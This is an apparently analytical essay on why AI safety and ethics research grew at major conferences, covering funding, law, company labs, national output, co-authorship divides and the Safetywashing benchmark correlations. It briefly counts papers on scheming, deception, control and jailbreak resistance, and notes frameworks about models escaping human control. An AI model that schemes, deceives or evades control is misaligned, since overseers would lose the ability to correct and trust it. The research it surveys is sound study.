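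NeurIPS will hold many workshops on agents from 11 to 13 December, which reflects the interest in such systems. Readers can't tell from the main-track totals, however, how far that track has turned from chatbots to agents. The July 2026 count has 53 papers on monitoring and nine on control, which means limiting the damage a model could do even if it were misaligned, but neither that count nor Silva and Oduro's has a category for agents that use tools. A paper on protecting an email assistant, for example, could fall under red-teaming, safeguards or adversarial robustness.

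## What drove the growth and who does the work

The spread of chatbots explains much of the rise in safety papers after 2023, but it came too late to explain the robustness papers of 2018 or the first FAccT conference. Failures of deployed systems, new laws, public funding, philanthropy and AI company labs may also have contributed. A first test of each is whether it came before the growth it might explain.

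### Seven developments and six possible causes

The table shows when each possible cause appeared relative to seven developments. "Before" means early enough to have helped start the development, "during" means while it was under way, "after" means too late to have started it, and a dash means no clear role. The public money column covers only programmes devoted to the subject, since ordinary research grants support every branch of machine learning.

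| Development | Failures in use | Law | Public money | Philanthropy | Company laboratories | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defences against adversarial examples, 2017–2018 | – | – | after | after | before | after |
| Explanation methods, 2016–2018 | during | during | during | – | before | after |
| Fairness conferences, 2018 | before | before | after | before | before | after |
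| NeurIPS impact statements, 2020 | before | – | – | – | before | – |
| Safety workshops, from 2016 | – | – | after | before | before | after |
| Mechanistic interpretability in the main track, 2023 | – | – | after | before | before | before |
| Safety of language models, 2024 | before | after | after | before | before | before |

Only the company laboratories came before all seven. Christian Szegedy worked at Google when he and his colleagues described adversarial examples, and most of the team behind *Concrete Problems* worked at Google or OpenAI. Google helped fund the first FAccT, and a DeepMind philosopher chaired the ethics review at NeurIPS. But these companies also produce much of ordinary machine learning research, so their presence in every case does little to explain why these subjects grew faster than others.

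Language models came early enough that they could have caused only two of the developments, but those two include most of the growth in frontier safety papers. The causes vary among the older themes.

### Failures of deployed systems

Public failures mattered most for fairness. ProPublica published its criticism of COMPAS in May 2016, 21 months before the first FAccT meeting, but the FAT/ML workshops were already running when it appeared. Silva and Oduro trace AI ethics to studies that found discrimination in deployed systems for face analysis, health care and web search. The studies they cite all appeared in 2018 or 2019, so they can't have prompted the founding of the conference, though they probably helped it grow. Sometimes the research itself reveals the failure, as *Gender Shades* did.

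Other developments began without a public failure. Researchers discovered adversarial examples in the laboratory, and *Concrete Problems* used an imaginary office robot as its example. The best-known circuit in mechanistic interpretability came from studying a task that GPT-2 performed almost perfectly.

For language models, failures and research increased together. The AI Incident Database, whose editors check reports of harm from AI, had fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. Some early failures were widely reported, such as when Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in February 2023, three months before the NeurIPS deadline. But when millions of people start using a technology, both failures and research interest will rise, even if neither causes the other. The database also depends heavily on English-language media, so part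 of its growth may reflect increased news coverage of AI.

### European law

The European Union adopted its privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in 2016, and it took effect in May 2018. It requires organisations to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In 2016 Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman argued that the law would create a right to explanation. Sandra Wachter and colleagues replied in 2017 that its binding text contains no such right. Doshi-Velez and Kim mentioned the law that year when they argued for studying interpretability, so researchers were using it to justify their work before it took effect.

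The GDPR is mainly a privacy law, so any effect on research should be clearest in papers on privacy. The figures in Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* fit this.

| Subtopic, six conferences | 2019 | 2020 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy and data governance | 39 | 124 | 3.2-fold |
| Fairness and bias | 57 | 98 | 1.7-fold |
| Transparency and explainability | 89 | 134 | 1.5-fold |
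| Security and safety | 162 | 168 | 1.04-fold |

Papers on security and safety, which the GDPR affects least, hardly increased. A delay of about two years is also plausible because research and review take time. Still, this is a single increase from a small starting number, and companies had their own reasons to develop privacy techniques. Google, for instance, wanted to improve its phone keyboard without collecting what people typed.

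The EU AI Act has had no such visible effect so far. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024. It requires makers of high-risk systems to be transparent, yet the number of papers on transparency and explainability fell in 2024. It may be too early to judge, because the submission deadlines for that year's main conferences had passed before the law came into force.

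Companies report a stronger influence from regulation. In a 2025 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, reproduced by Stanford HAI, 60% of organisations said that the GDPR influenced their decisions on responsible AI, and 43% said the same of the AI Act. Companies employ and fund many researchers, so these laws may have influenced conference research indirectly, but the survey didn't cover research papers.

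### Public money

Governments have funded all four themes, though mostly after the research had begun to grow.

| Programme | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA, Explainable AI | announced August 2016, ran from 2017 to 2021 | about $70 million, according to press reports |
| DARPA, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception | announced February 2019, teams at work from 2020 | multi-million-dollar contracts |
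| US National Science Foundation (NSF) and Amazon, Fairness in AI | 2019 | $20 million over three years, half from each |
| NSF, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | first awards October 2023 | $10.9 million |
| UK AI Security Institute, Systemic Safety Grants | announced May 2024, opened October 2024 | up to £8.5 million |
| UK AI Security Institute and partners, The Alignment Project | July 2025 | £15 million |

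DARPA's Explainable AI programme probably did more to sustain research on explanation after 2017 than to start it. LIME came out in the same month that DARPA announced the programme, and the programme's teams had been at work for only about seven months when NIPS held its debate on interpretability in December 2017. It is still the only programme that began early enough to have shaped its subject from near the start.

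DARPA's robustness teams began work two years after Athalye and colleagues broke seven new defences. By then, robustness research already had methods, critics and guidelines. Similarly, the NSF's fairness programme with Amazon came a year after the first FAccT meeting.

The public grants for safety came too late to cause the 2024 jump. The NSF announced its first awards a month after the ICLR 2024 deadline and three months before the ICML 2024 deadline. A professor could hardly have hired a student in three months, let alone finished a project. The British institute opened its first round of grants after all the main deadlines for the 2024 conferences had passed.

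Public grants could account for some of the growth in 2025 and 2026. At a rough cost of $100,000 a year for a doctoral student, $10.9 million would pay for 109 years of a student's work, which is a lot for a subject with only 101 papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS in 2023. Showing that the grants contributed would require a count of papers by funder.

Public and private money are also hard to separate. The NSF's safety programme was a partnership with Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder of AI safety research, and a related foundation, Good Ventures. The Alignment Project combines British government money with contributions from companies and charities.

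### Philanthropy and company grants

Charities began funding safety research much earlier. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute distributed about $7 million, mostly from Elon Musk, among 37 projects. Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025) gave $5.6 million to a new safety centre at Berkeley in 2016 and $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. It later supported Redwood Research, where most of the researchers who identified the GPT-2 circuit worked.

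Charities and wealthy donors also paid for research on the social effects of AI, including fairness, before fairness research had a conference. In January 2017 several donors, including the Knight Foundation and LinkedIn's co-founder Reid Hoffman, announced a $27 million fund for the ethics and governance of AI. The MIT Media Lab, where Buolamwini was a student, was one of the two main institutions involved, but this doesn't prove that the fund paid for *Gender Shades*.

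Philanthropy alone can't have produced the growth in main-track papers, because ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS still published hardly any frontier safety papers four years after the Future of Life Institute's grants. The grants may have worked slowly, by training people who could later supervise others, or they may have had little effect until language models gave more researchers something to test.

In December 2023, OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for outside safety researchers, with support from Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt. Open Philanthropy invited applications for about $40 million in February 2025. Both announcements came after the steep growth in papers had begun, so funding was probably a response to the growth as well as a cause of it.

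### The organisations behind the papers

The July 2026 count also examined who had supported the safety papers. The team searched each paper's first page and acknowledgements for names on a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. A language model then checked whether each name was an author's employer, a source of support or only a passing mention. Of some 2,300 papers whose text the team could obtain, about 600 (26%) had a confirmed link to a name on the list.

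The ranking of organisations depends on how credit is given. When each paper had one lead organisation, MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with experienced mentors, came first with 48 papers. Mila, an AI research institute in Montréal, had 46, and Google DeepMind had 42. The rules favoured MATS and Mila, because a training programme could count as the leader even if the authors only thanked it, and the model sometimes credited Mila with papers its members had only helped to write. A company counted only if its own staff led the work.

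The companies are far ahead when each paper is credited to every author's employer. Google DeepMind appears on 107 papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. Much of their contribution is therefore joint work with universities and other groups, which may give students access to ideas and computers they would not otherwise have.

Authors credit Open Philanthropy far more often than any other charity, in 120 papers compared with ten for the Long-Term Future Fund and eight for the Future of Life Institute. That is only about 5% of the safety papers, but this count leaves out indirect support. For example, Open Philanthropy has funded MATS, and a student there may thank the programme without mentioning Open Philanthropy.

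A broader definition of safety gives a different list of contributors. The Emerging Technology Observatory counted English-language articles on AI safety published from 2019 to 2024 in conferences, journals and other outlets. Carnegie Mellon University had the most, with 646, followed by Tsinghua University with 588 and the Chinese Academy of Sciences with 494. Eight of the ten largest contributors were universities or academies. Microsoft had 326 articles and IBM 241. OpenAI and Anthropic are prominent in frontier safety but were not among the ten leading companies, so they contribute little to the much larger literature on making ordinary systems reliable.

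### A funded community or researchers outside it

In 2023 Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argued that AI safety was the work of a distinct community. As Silva and Oduro describe the argument, members of this community are concerned about catastrophic risk, share methods and terms, and have overlapping sources of funding. The community developed mainly outside universities. Ahmed and colleagues examined how web forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions drew people into it and spread its ideas. On this view, donors and organisers built the field before other machine learning researchers took an interest.

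The July 2026 count supports part of this account. In 2019, five of the nine frontier safety papers had a link to an organisation or funder on the team's list. By 2026, 150 of 954 did, or 16%. Linked papers increased 30-fold, while papers with no known link increased 200-fold, from four to 804, and accounted for about 85% of the total increase.

The drop in 2026 looks suspiciously steep and may be partly a measurement error. The share of linked papers fell to 16%, from about a third in 2020 to 2025 (some 445 of 1,320, after subtracting 2019 and 2026 from the total of about 600). The team could not retrieve 45 of the ICML papers, and some of the texts it did retrieve may have been versions submitted for anonymous review, which leave out authors' employers and funders. The search would have missed those papers' links.

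Even a large error would probably not change the conclusion that most of the growth came from outside the community. For linked papers to account for half of the increase since 2019, almost 480 of the 954 papers from 2026 would need a link, and the search would have to have missed more than two thirds of those. This is unlikely if the list is reasonably complete, though any safety group missing from it would count as outside the community.

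The papers' subjects also suggest that the community worried about catastrophe did not produce most of them. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers that Silva and Oduro confirmed are about control, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risks, subjects on which that community would presumably have written more. However, it publishes much of its work on forums and company websites, which a count of conference papers leaves out.

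These figures don't measure influence. A student with no link to any safety organisation might train a sparse autoencoder because Anthropic made the method popular, or compare a new loss function with OpenAI's training method. The paper would count as outside work even though its subject came from the community. A researcher with a grant from Open Philanthropy might have written their paper without the grant. The list also combines charities with AI companies, so a link doesn't show whether an author was worried about catastrophe or employed to improve a product.

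The team suggests studying citations, which could show whether papers from outside the community build on its research. This would help, but authors often cite well-known work as a formality. Interviews with authors who published their first safety paper in 2024 would be better evidence of why they chose the subject.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue instead that safety research grew out of ordinary engineering. They mapped the terms that often appear together in the titles and abstracts of their 383 papers and found four groups. One concerns people, trust and accountability. The others deal with keeping a learning program within safe limits, making classifiers reliable when data are noisy, and resisting attacks. Engineers have long worked on similar problems in control theory, reliability engineering and computer security. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that safety research is a natural extension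 of these traditions and needn't depend on a belief in existential risk.

Their method favours this result. They searched for words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", which also picks up much ordinary engineering, and they acknowledge leaving out the funded community's web forums. The narrow definition used for the conference counts has the opposite bias, because it follows the research agendas of that community and the AI companies.

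These accounts can all be partly right, because they describe different work. Engineers and robustness researchers had studied unreliable systems for years before safety became a common label. A small, funded community developed the narrower subject of misaligned and dangerous AI. After 2023, researchers with no known link to that community wrote most of the new papers on that subject.

### China and the United States

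The national figures changed abruptly in 2025. In its 2025 and 2026 reports, Stanford HAI gives the following numbers of responsible AI papers at the six conferences it tracks.

| Country | 2024, as reported in 2025 | 2024, as reported in 2026 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 669 | 788 | 394 |
| China | 268 | 322 | 812 |

China's total rose 2.5-fold in a year, while the American total fell by half. Singapore followed with 112 papers, the United Kingdom with 103 and Hong Kong with 98. The totals for the ten leading countries and territories add up to 1,811, more than the 1,521 papers in all, so a paper with authors in several countries must count more than once.

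Stanford HAI calls the reversal sharp but consistent with China's general lead in AI publications and citations. But a lead built over many years doesn't explain such a large change in a single year. The change would require American authors to have published half as many of these papers while the conferences grew by 36%.

The 2024 figures also changed between the two reports, rising by 18% for the United States and 20% for China, although the total for all countries stayed at 1,278. This suggests that Stanford HAI revised how it assigns papers to countries, or identified the nationality of more institutions. The revision alone can't explain the reversal, because it raised both figures by about the same proportion and left the United States far ahead in 2024.

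In the appendix to its 2026 report, Stanford HAI lists the keywords, which include "adversarial attack" and "red teaming" but not "robustness", "alignment" or "jailbreak". People checked the papers that matched the most ambiguous words, such as "bias", and a language model checked the rest. Stanford HAI doesn't explain how it assigns a paper with authors in both China and the United States, so a change of method remains possible.

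The Emerging Technology Observatory found a much more gradual shift. From 2019 to 2024, American institutions contributed to 11,829 safety articles and Chinese ones to 6,772. Yearly American output grew by 66% over the period, or about 11% a year, and Chinese output by 365%, or about 36% a year. If the papers at Stanford HAI's six conferences had grown at those rates, the United States would have had about 872 in 2025 and China about 438, and China would overtake the United States around 2028.

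This comparison is rough, because the Observatory covers many more publications and a different range of subjects. But it gives good reason to believe that China's share is growing quickly and to doubt that the two countries changed places in a single year. Other researchers could check this if they had a list of the 2024 and 2025 papers with the countries assigned to each.

Stanford HAI reports that Europe's output fell in 2024 and again in 2025, which suggests that European law was not a strong driver of growth, even as the AI Act approached. However, the same doubts apply to those figures, and the Act also binds foreign companies that sell in Europe. China's growth is harder to attribute to the charities that supported early safety research, since most of their money went to groups in the United States and Britain. By contrast, students in both China and the United States could download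 language models.

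## What kind of research the growth produced

A paper on jailbreaks can follow the same pattern as the standard machine learning paper of 2017, with a new method and a table of higher scores. An increase in safety and interpretability papers therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the field's research has changed.

### What authors valued before the growth

*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021) provides a baseline from the 100 most cited papers at NeurIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. The researchers read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of each paper and, across more than 3,500 sentences, marked every quality presented as desirable in research.

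Birhane and colleagues found 59 such values. Performance appeared in 96% of the papers, generalisation in 89%, building on past work in 88%, quantitative evidence in 85%, efficiency in 84% and novelty in 77%. No paper mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. They also recorded how authors connected their work to a social need.

| Connection to a need of society | Papers |
|---|---|
| None mentioned | 68% |
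| Mentioned without justification | 17% |
| Partly justified | 11% |
| Rigorously justified | 4% |

Only one paper discussed possible harm, and one more mentioned it. The papers date from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, before NeurIPS required impact statements, so the figures show what authors wrote about harm without being asked. The share of papers with an author at a company rose from 24% in the first two years to 55% in the last two.

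Birhane and colleagues chose the most cited papers for their influence. These papers aren't typical, since a training method that thousands of people use will collect more citations than a study of its harms. Pairs of readers also agreed only moderately on which values a paper contained (a kappa of 0.45), though they agreed more on its treatment of social needs and harms.

Birhane and colleagues also argue that researchers define the leading values in ways that give more power to those who already have it. This claim depends on how they interpret the texts, not only on the counts. A method that makes training cheaper, for instance, could help a small university as well as a large company. The study won a distinguished paper award at FAccT in 2022, according to the AI research news site AIhub.

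*Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) uses automatic labelling to extend this approach to other branches of computer science. Birhane and colleagues had tried keyword searches and simple classifiers and found that these missed values authors expressed indirectly. Newer language models may do better, but any study that labels thousands of abstracts by machine could have the same problem.

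### Evidence from models and evidence from people

The safety papers of 2020 to 2025 fit the older pattern closely. Of the 2,182 Silva and Oduro confirmed, 72% are about interpretability, red-teaming or alignment training. The next table lists the methods and evidence their model found in the abstracts, and a paper can have several.

| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
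| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Analysis of a model's internals | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Attacks on a model | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| Human studies | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Data from participants | 1.1% | 9.8% |
| Systems already in use | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

An automated metric is a score a program can calculate, such as the share of jailbreaks that succeed. Human studies account for about 24 safety papers and audits for about nine. The true numbers are probably higher, because authors may ask people to rate a model's replies without mentioning it in the abstract.

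Most ethics papers use automated metrics too, and only about one in ten involves a study of people. Almost half of the ethics papers at NeurIPS and ICML are about privacy, and researchers can often test a privacy method without recruiting participants. Machine learning researchers in general therefore prefer automated metrics, though the preference is stronger in safety research.

One defence of this preference is that answering questions about models requires evidence from models. Wang and colleagues had to switch off attention heads to find out how GPT-2 picks a name, which they could not have learned by interviewing its users. This defence works for most interpretability research, which makes up about a third of the safety papers.

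It is less convincing for red-teaming and alignment training. If a researcher persuades a chatbot to describe how to make a poison, the experiment shows that the model can produce the text, but not whether the text would help a poisoner more than a library book would. A language model that judges replies can measure whether training has changed them, but it can't determine whether users are better off. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate with human judges as well as language models, so safety researchers can study people. But such studies are slower and more expensive, and university researchers can seldom observe how people use a company's product.

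Roytburg and Miller describe a related complaint about ethics research that they call the scoping argument. An engineer who reads that a system should be more inclusive may not know what to change in its training. A numerical target solves that problem, but the engineer may then improve the wrong thing.

### Research on catastrophic risks

Very few of the papers directly address the dangers that supporters of safety research stress most in public. The table compares figures for the ten venues with those from the July 2026 count of ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS.

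| Main topic | Ten venues, 2020–2025 | Three conferences, 2019–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming and deception | 14 | 34 |
| Dangerous-capability tests | 11 | 55 |
| Control | 2 | 9 |
| Biological risk | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 28 (1.3%) | 101 (4.3%) |

The second total is more than three times the first, so the exact share is uncertain, but it is small in both counts. Both counts sort papers by main topic, so a method for reading a model's internal signals would count as interpretability even if its purpose was to detect deception. The figures therefore measure direct work on these dangers and leave out research that might help indirectly.

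Practical obstacles may also explain some of the scarcity. Few outsiders can test a company's most capable model before its release, and researchers may have good reasons not to publish the details of a test for biological weapons.

### Harm to people and the argument about race

Silva and Oduro found that 246 safety abstracts (11.3%) mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 77.8% of ethics abstracts. The safety share was almost the same in 2020–2022 as in 2023–2025, but it was 2% for interpretability, 17% for alignment training, 22% for red-teaming and 46% for the 13 papers on auditing.

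The definitions produce part of this gap. Ethics papers are defined as being about harm to people and groups. But when checking whether abstracts mentioned such harm, the model was instructed to ignore general references to "harmful content" and to catastrophic risk, so an abstract that warned only of human extinction would not count. The finding that 37% of safety abstracts name no harm of any kind is harder to explain this way.

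Silva and Oduro mainly argue that this research leaves out racial harm, especially harm to Black people. They draw on the philosopher Sylvia Wynter, who argued that Western thought treats one kind of person, the white middle-class man, as if he stood for all of humanity. They see something similar in the accepted definition of safety, under which some people's suffering counts as a catastrophe and other people's counts as bias. AI companies' safety frameworks require action when a model could help with weapons or cyberattacks or escape human control. Most have no such rule for a model that treats Black users worse, though Silva and Oduro name Nvidia and Cohere as exceptions.

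Only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and six of those mention it only as a detail of a data set. None names Black communities, while 77 ethics papers do. This result is partly built in, as Silva and Oduro acknowledge, because their instructions sent most work on social bias in language models to the ethics class. They therefore offer three further measures, which they consider independent of the class labels:

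- **How often safety papers discuss race.** This depends on the labels more than they suggest. If the instructions move a paper on a chatbot's racism to ethics, the number of safety papers on race falls.
- **The words that authors use for racial harm.** Of 254 papers focused on race, three describe the harm in the language of safety. This is better evidence, although the model knew each paper's class when it judged the wording.
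- **Where the papers appear.** The concentration of race research at FAccT and AIES doesn't depend on whether a paper counts as ethics or safety.

Some of the 254 papers found that measures meant to make systems safer, such as filters for toxic language, can harm speakers of African American English. A filter that wrongly blocks ordinary speech has failed at its own task, but the papers presented these failures as ethics problems.

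The evidence supports the claim that researchers rarely treat racial harm as a safety problem, but the reason is unclear. Researchers who write "bias" may be using the established term, and may consider the harm as serious as a jailbreak. The label still matters if companies act only on what their safety frameworks cover.

### The divide between safety and ethics researchers

Roytburg and Miller studied the same division through co-authorship. They scored 6,442 papers by the share of each paper's safety and ethics keywords that were safety keywords. Of these papers, 2,874 had only safety keywords (a score of 1), 2,959 had only ethics keywords (a score of 0) and 609 (9.5%) had both. They scored authors in the same way, based on all their papers, and linked any two who had written a paper together. To keep the network manageable, they left out authors with only one paper, who made up 78% of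 all authors.

Homophily is the share of links that join two people from the same group. Suppose a small network has five links between safety researchers, three between ethics researchers and two between the groups. Eight of the ten links stay within a group, so homophily is 80%. Within-group links make up five of the seven links that involve safety researchers (71%) and three of the five that involve ethics researchers (60%). Both percentages are below 80% because each group's total includes the two links between the groups.

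In the real network, homophily was 83.1%, with 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. If the same people had chosen co-authors at random, about half of the links would have stayed within a group. These percentages are consistent with each other only if there were two groups, but 51% of the authors had mixed scores. The calculation therefore seems to have excluded those authors or assigned each of them to one of the groups.

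The method itself also raises the measured homophily, because when two people write a safety paper together, the paper links them and moves both their scores towards safety. Specialists in any two neighbouring subjects would probably look divided on this measure. Comparing another pair of subjects, such as computer vision and language processing, would show whether 83.1% is unusual.

Roytburg and Miller then asked how many people the connection between the two groups depends on. They traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers and counted how many passed through the authors with the most links. For comparison, they shuffled the safety and ethics labels and, separately, rewired the links at random while keeping each author's number of links the same.

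| Best-connected authors | Real network | Shuffled labels | Rewired links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Top 5% | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |

The paper's abstract says that 5% of papers supply more than 85% of the connections, but these results are about authors. Most of the concentration also remains when the labels are random. A few people with many co-authors connect most research networks, so losing them would also damage links within safety and within ethics.

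Other results suggest a real but moderate separation between safety and ethics researchers. Within five steps, 16.9% of pairs with one researcher from each group could reach each other, compared with 21.5% expected under random labels. The figure was 23.6% for pairs of safety researchers and 15.0% for pairs of ethics researchers, so ethics researchers were slightly less connected to one another than to safety researchers. At seven steps, the separation was no longer statistically significant.

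Co-authorship also can't show whether researchers read and use each other's work. Roytburg and Miller recommend joint conference tracks and shared tests, such as one that requires a model to both resist jailbreaks and treat groups fairly. They also suggest using interpretability methods in audits for discrimination. Researchers could easily add a shared test to existing papers, but a joint project would require them to agree on what counts as evidence.

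### Safety benchmarks and general ability

A higher score on a safety test may mean only that a model has become better at everything. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, a NeurIPS paper, examined how often this happens. They use "safetywashing" for presenting an improvement in general ability as progress on safety. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect the results of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning.
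2. Rescale each test so that its average is 0 and its variance is 1.
3. Find the weighted sum of the 12 results that varies most between the models. This is each model's capability score.
4. Rank the models by capability and by their results on a safety test, and calculate how well the rankings agree.

If there were only two equally important tests, each would have a weight of about 0.71, and a model one standard deviation above average on both would score 1.41. The actual capability score captured 70.8% of the variation in the 12 tests, so a single number describes much of the difference between models.

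For the last step, Ren and colleagues used Spearman's correlation. When there are no ties, it equals

*ρ* = 1 − 6 Σ *d*² / [*n*(*n*² − 1)],

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. If four models have the same order on both lists except that the last two swap places, *ρ* is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8, or 80%. Ren and colleagues call anything below 40% low. For comparison, the mathematics sections of the two main American college admission tests have a correlation of 81.5%.

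| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Writes replies that people tend to prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists prompts that people wrote to get round safeguards | −31.4% |
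| Sycophancy | Doesn't repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the safety benchmarks largely measured general ability, so a developer could raise those scores by training a larger model. More capable models did worse on the benchmarks that correlated negatively with general ability, so developers could not improve those scores simply by adding computing power.

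Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, shows how the choice of measure can hide a safety problem. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence, while another is right 90% of the time and always reports 100%. The first is perfectly calibrated and the second is overconfident. Yet the Brier score, a common measure of error, favours the second:

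Brier score = (accuracy − confidence)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

The first model scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24 and the second scores 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10, where lower is better. The second term rewards accuracy. Across language models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure based only on the first term.

One objection is that careful researchers compare safety methods on the same model. A paper on a new version of DPO usually applies the old and new methods to one model, so the differences between large and small models don't matter. Ren and colleagues reply that such controls rarely last once a benchmark becomes popular. Early work on blurred and noisy images used measures that adjusted for general accuracy, but later researchers abandoned them. Ren and colleagues also criticise Google DeepMind for reporting as a safety result one part of a social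 bias test that the test's makers had included only for comparison. These examples support their worry about companies' claims more than a general criticism of conference papers.

Another objection is that alignment may not track ability when it matters most, because a model could remain capable in a new situation but pursue the wrong goal there. Ren and colleagues answer that the usual preference tests don't capture such cases. This is a good reason to build better tests, but it doesn't justify their broader conclusion that alignment theory is a counterproductive guide to research.

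A high correlation also does not show what caused it. Companies with the most capable models may also spend more on safety training, so their models would score well on both. And if larger models do repeat fewer falsehoods, their users benefit even though nobody set out to improve safety. Ren and colleagues advise leaving such problems to ordinary progress and working on those that persist or get worse as models grow.

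Ren and colleagues' results differ across the three largest areas of safety research. Resistance to jailbreaks, the concern of much red-teaming, is distinct from general ability, unlike the usual measures of alignment training. The study left out transparency and other subjects without established benchmarks, so it offers little guidance on interpretability. Ren and colleagues had helped create several of the benchmarks they tested, including ETHICS, which did badly, and WMDP, which did well.

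Ren and colleagues suggest three reasons for safetywashing. People may accept work as safety research because a well-known safety team produced it, companies want to look responsible, and grant applicants describe their projects in terms funders like. The last reason could also explain some of the relabelling in the paper counts, though Ren and colleagues didn't measure how often applicants do this.

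### Work that the conference counts miss

The main tracks contain only part of safety research. Silva and Oduro excluded workshops, journals, preprints and company reports. They also left out the conferences' separate tracks for data sets and benchmarks, an obvious place for new tests of dangerous behaviour. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh name web forums, company research and preprints as gaps in their review.

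This matters most for the topics with the fewest conference papers. In 2024 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind released their tests of dangerous capabilities as a preprint, and companies describe similar tests in system cards. The count of 28 papers on catastrophic risks is therefore a poor estimate of how much research exists on those subjects, though it better indicates how little of it has reached the main tracks.

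Nobody has measured the research missing from conference counts well enough to correct the totals. Adding preprints would count some papers twice, because authors often post a paper online before a conference accepts it. Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints partly for this reason. Forum posts range from careful experiments to short comments, so counting them would require a rule for which ones qualify as research.

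The conference totals also exclude ethics work published in law journals, books and news investigations. For example, ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS, which influenced the debate about fairness, was a news story.
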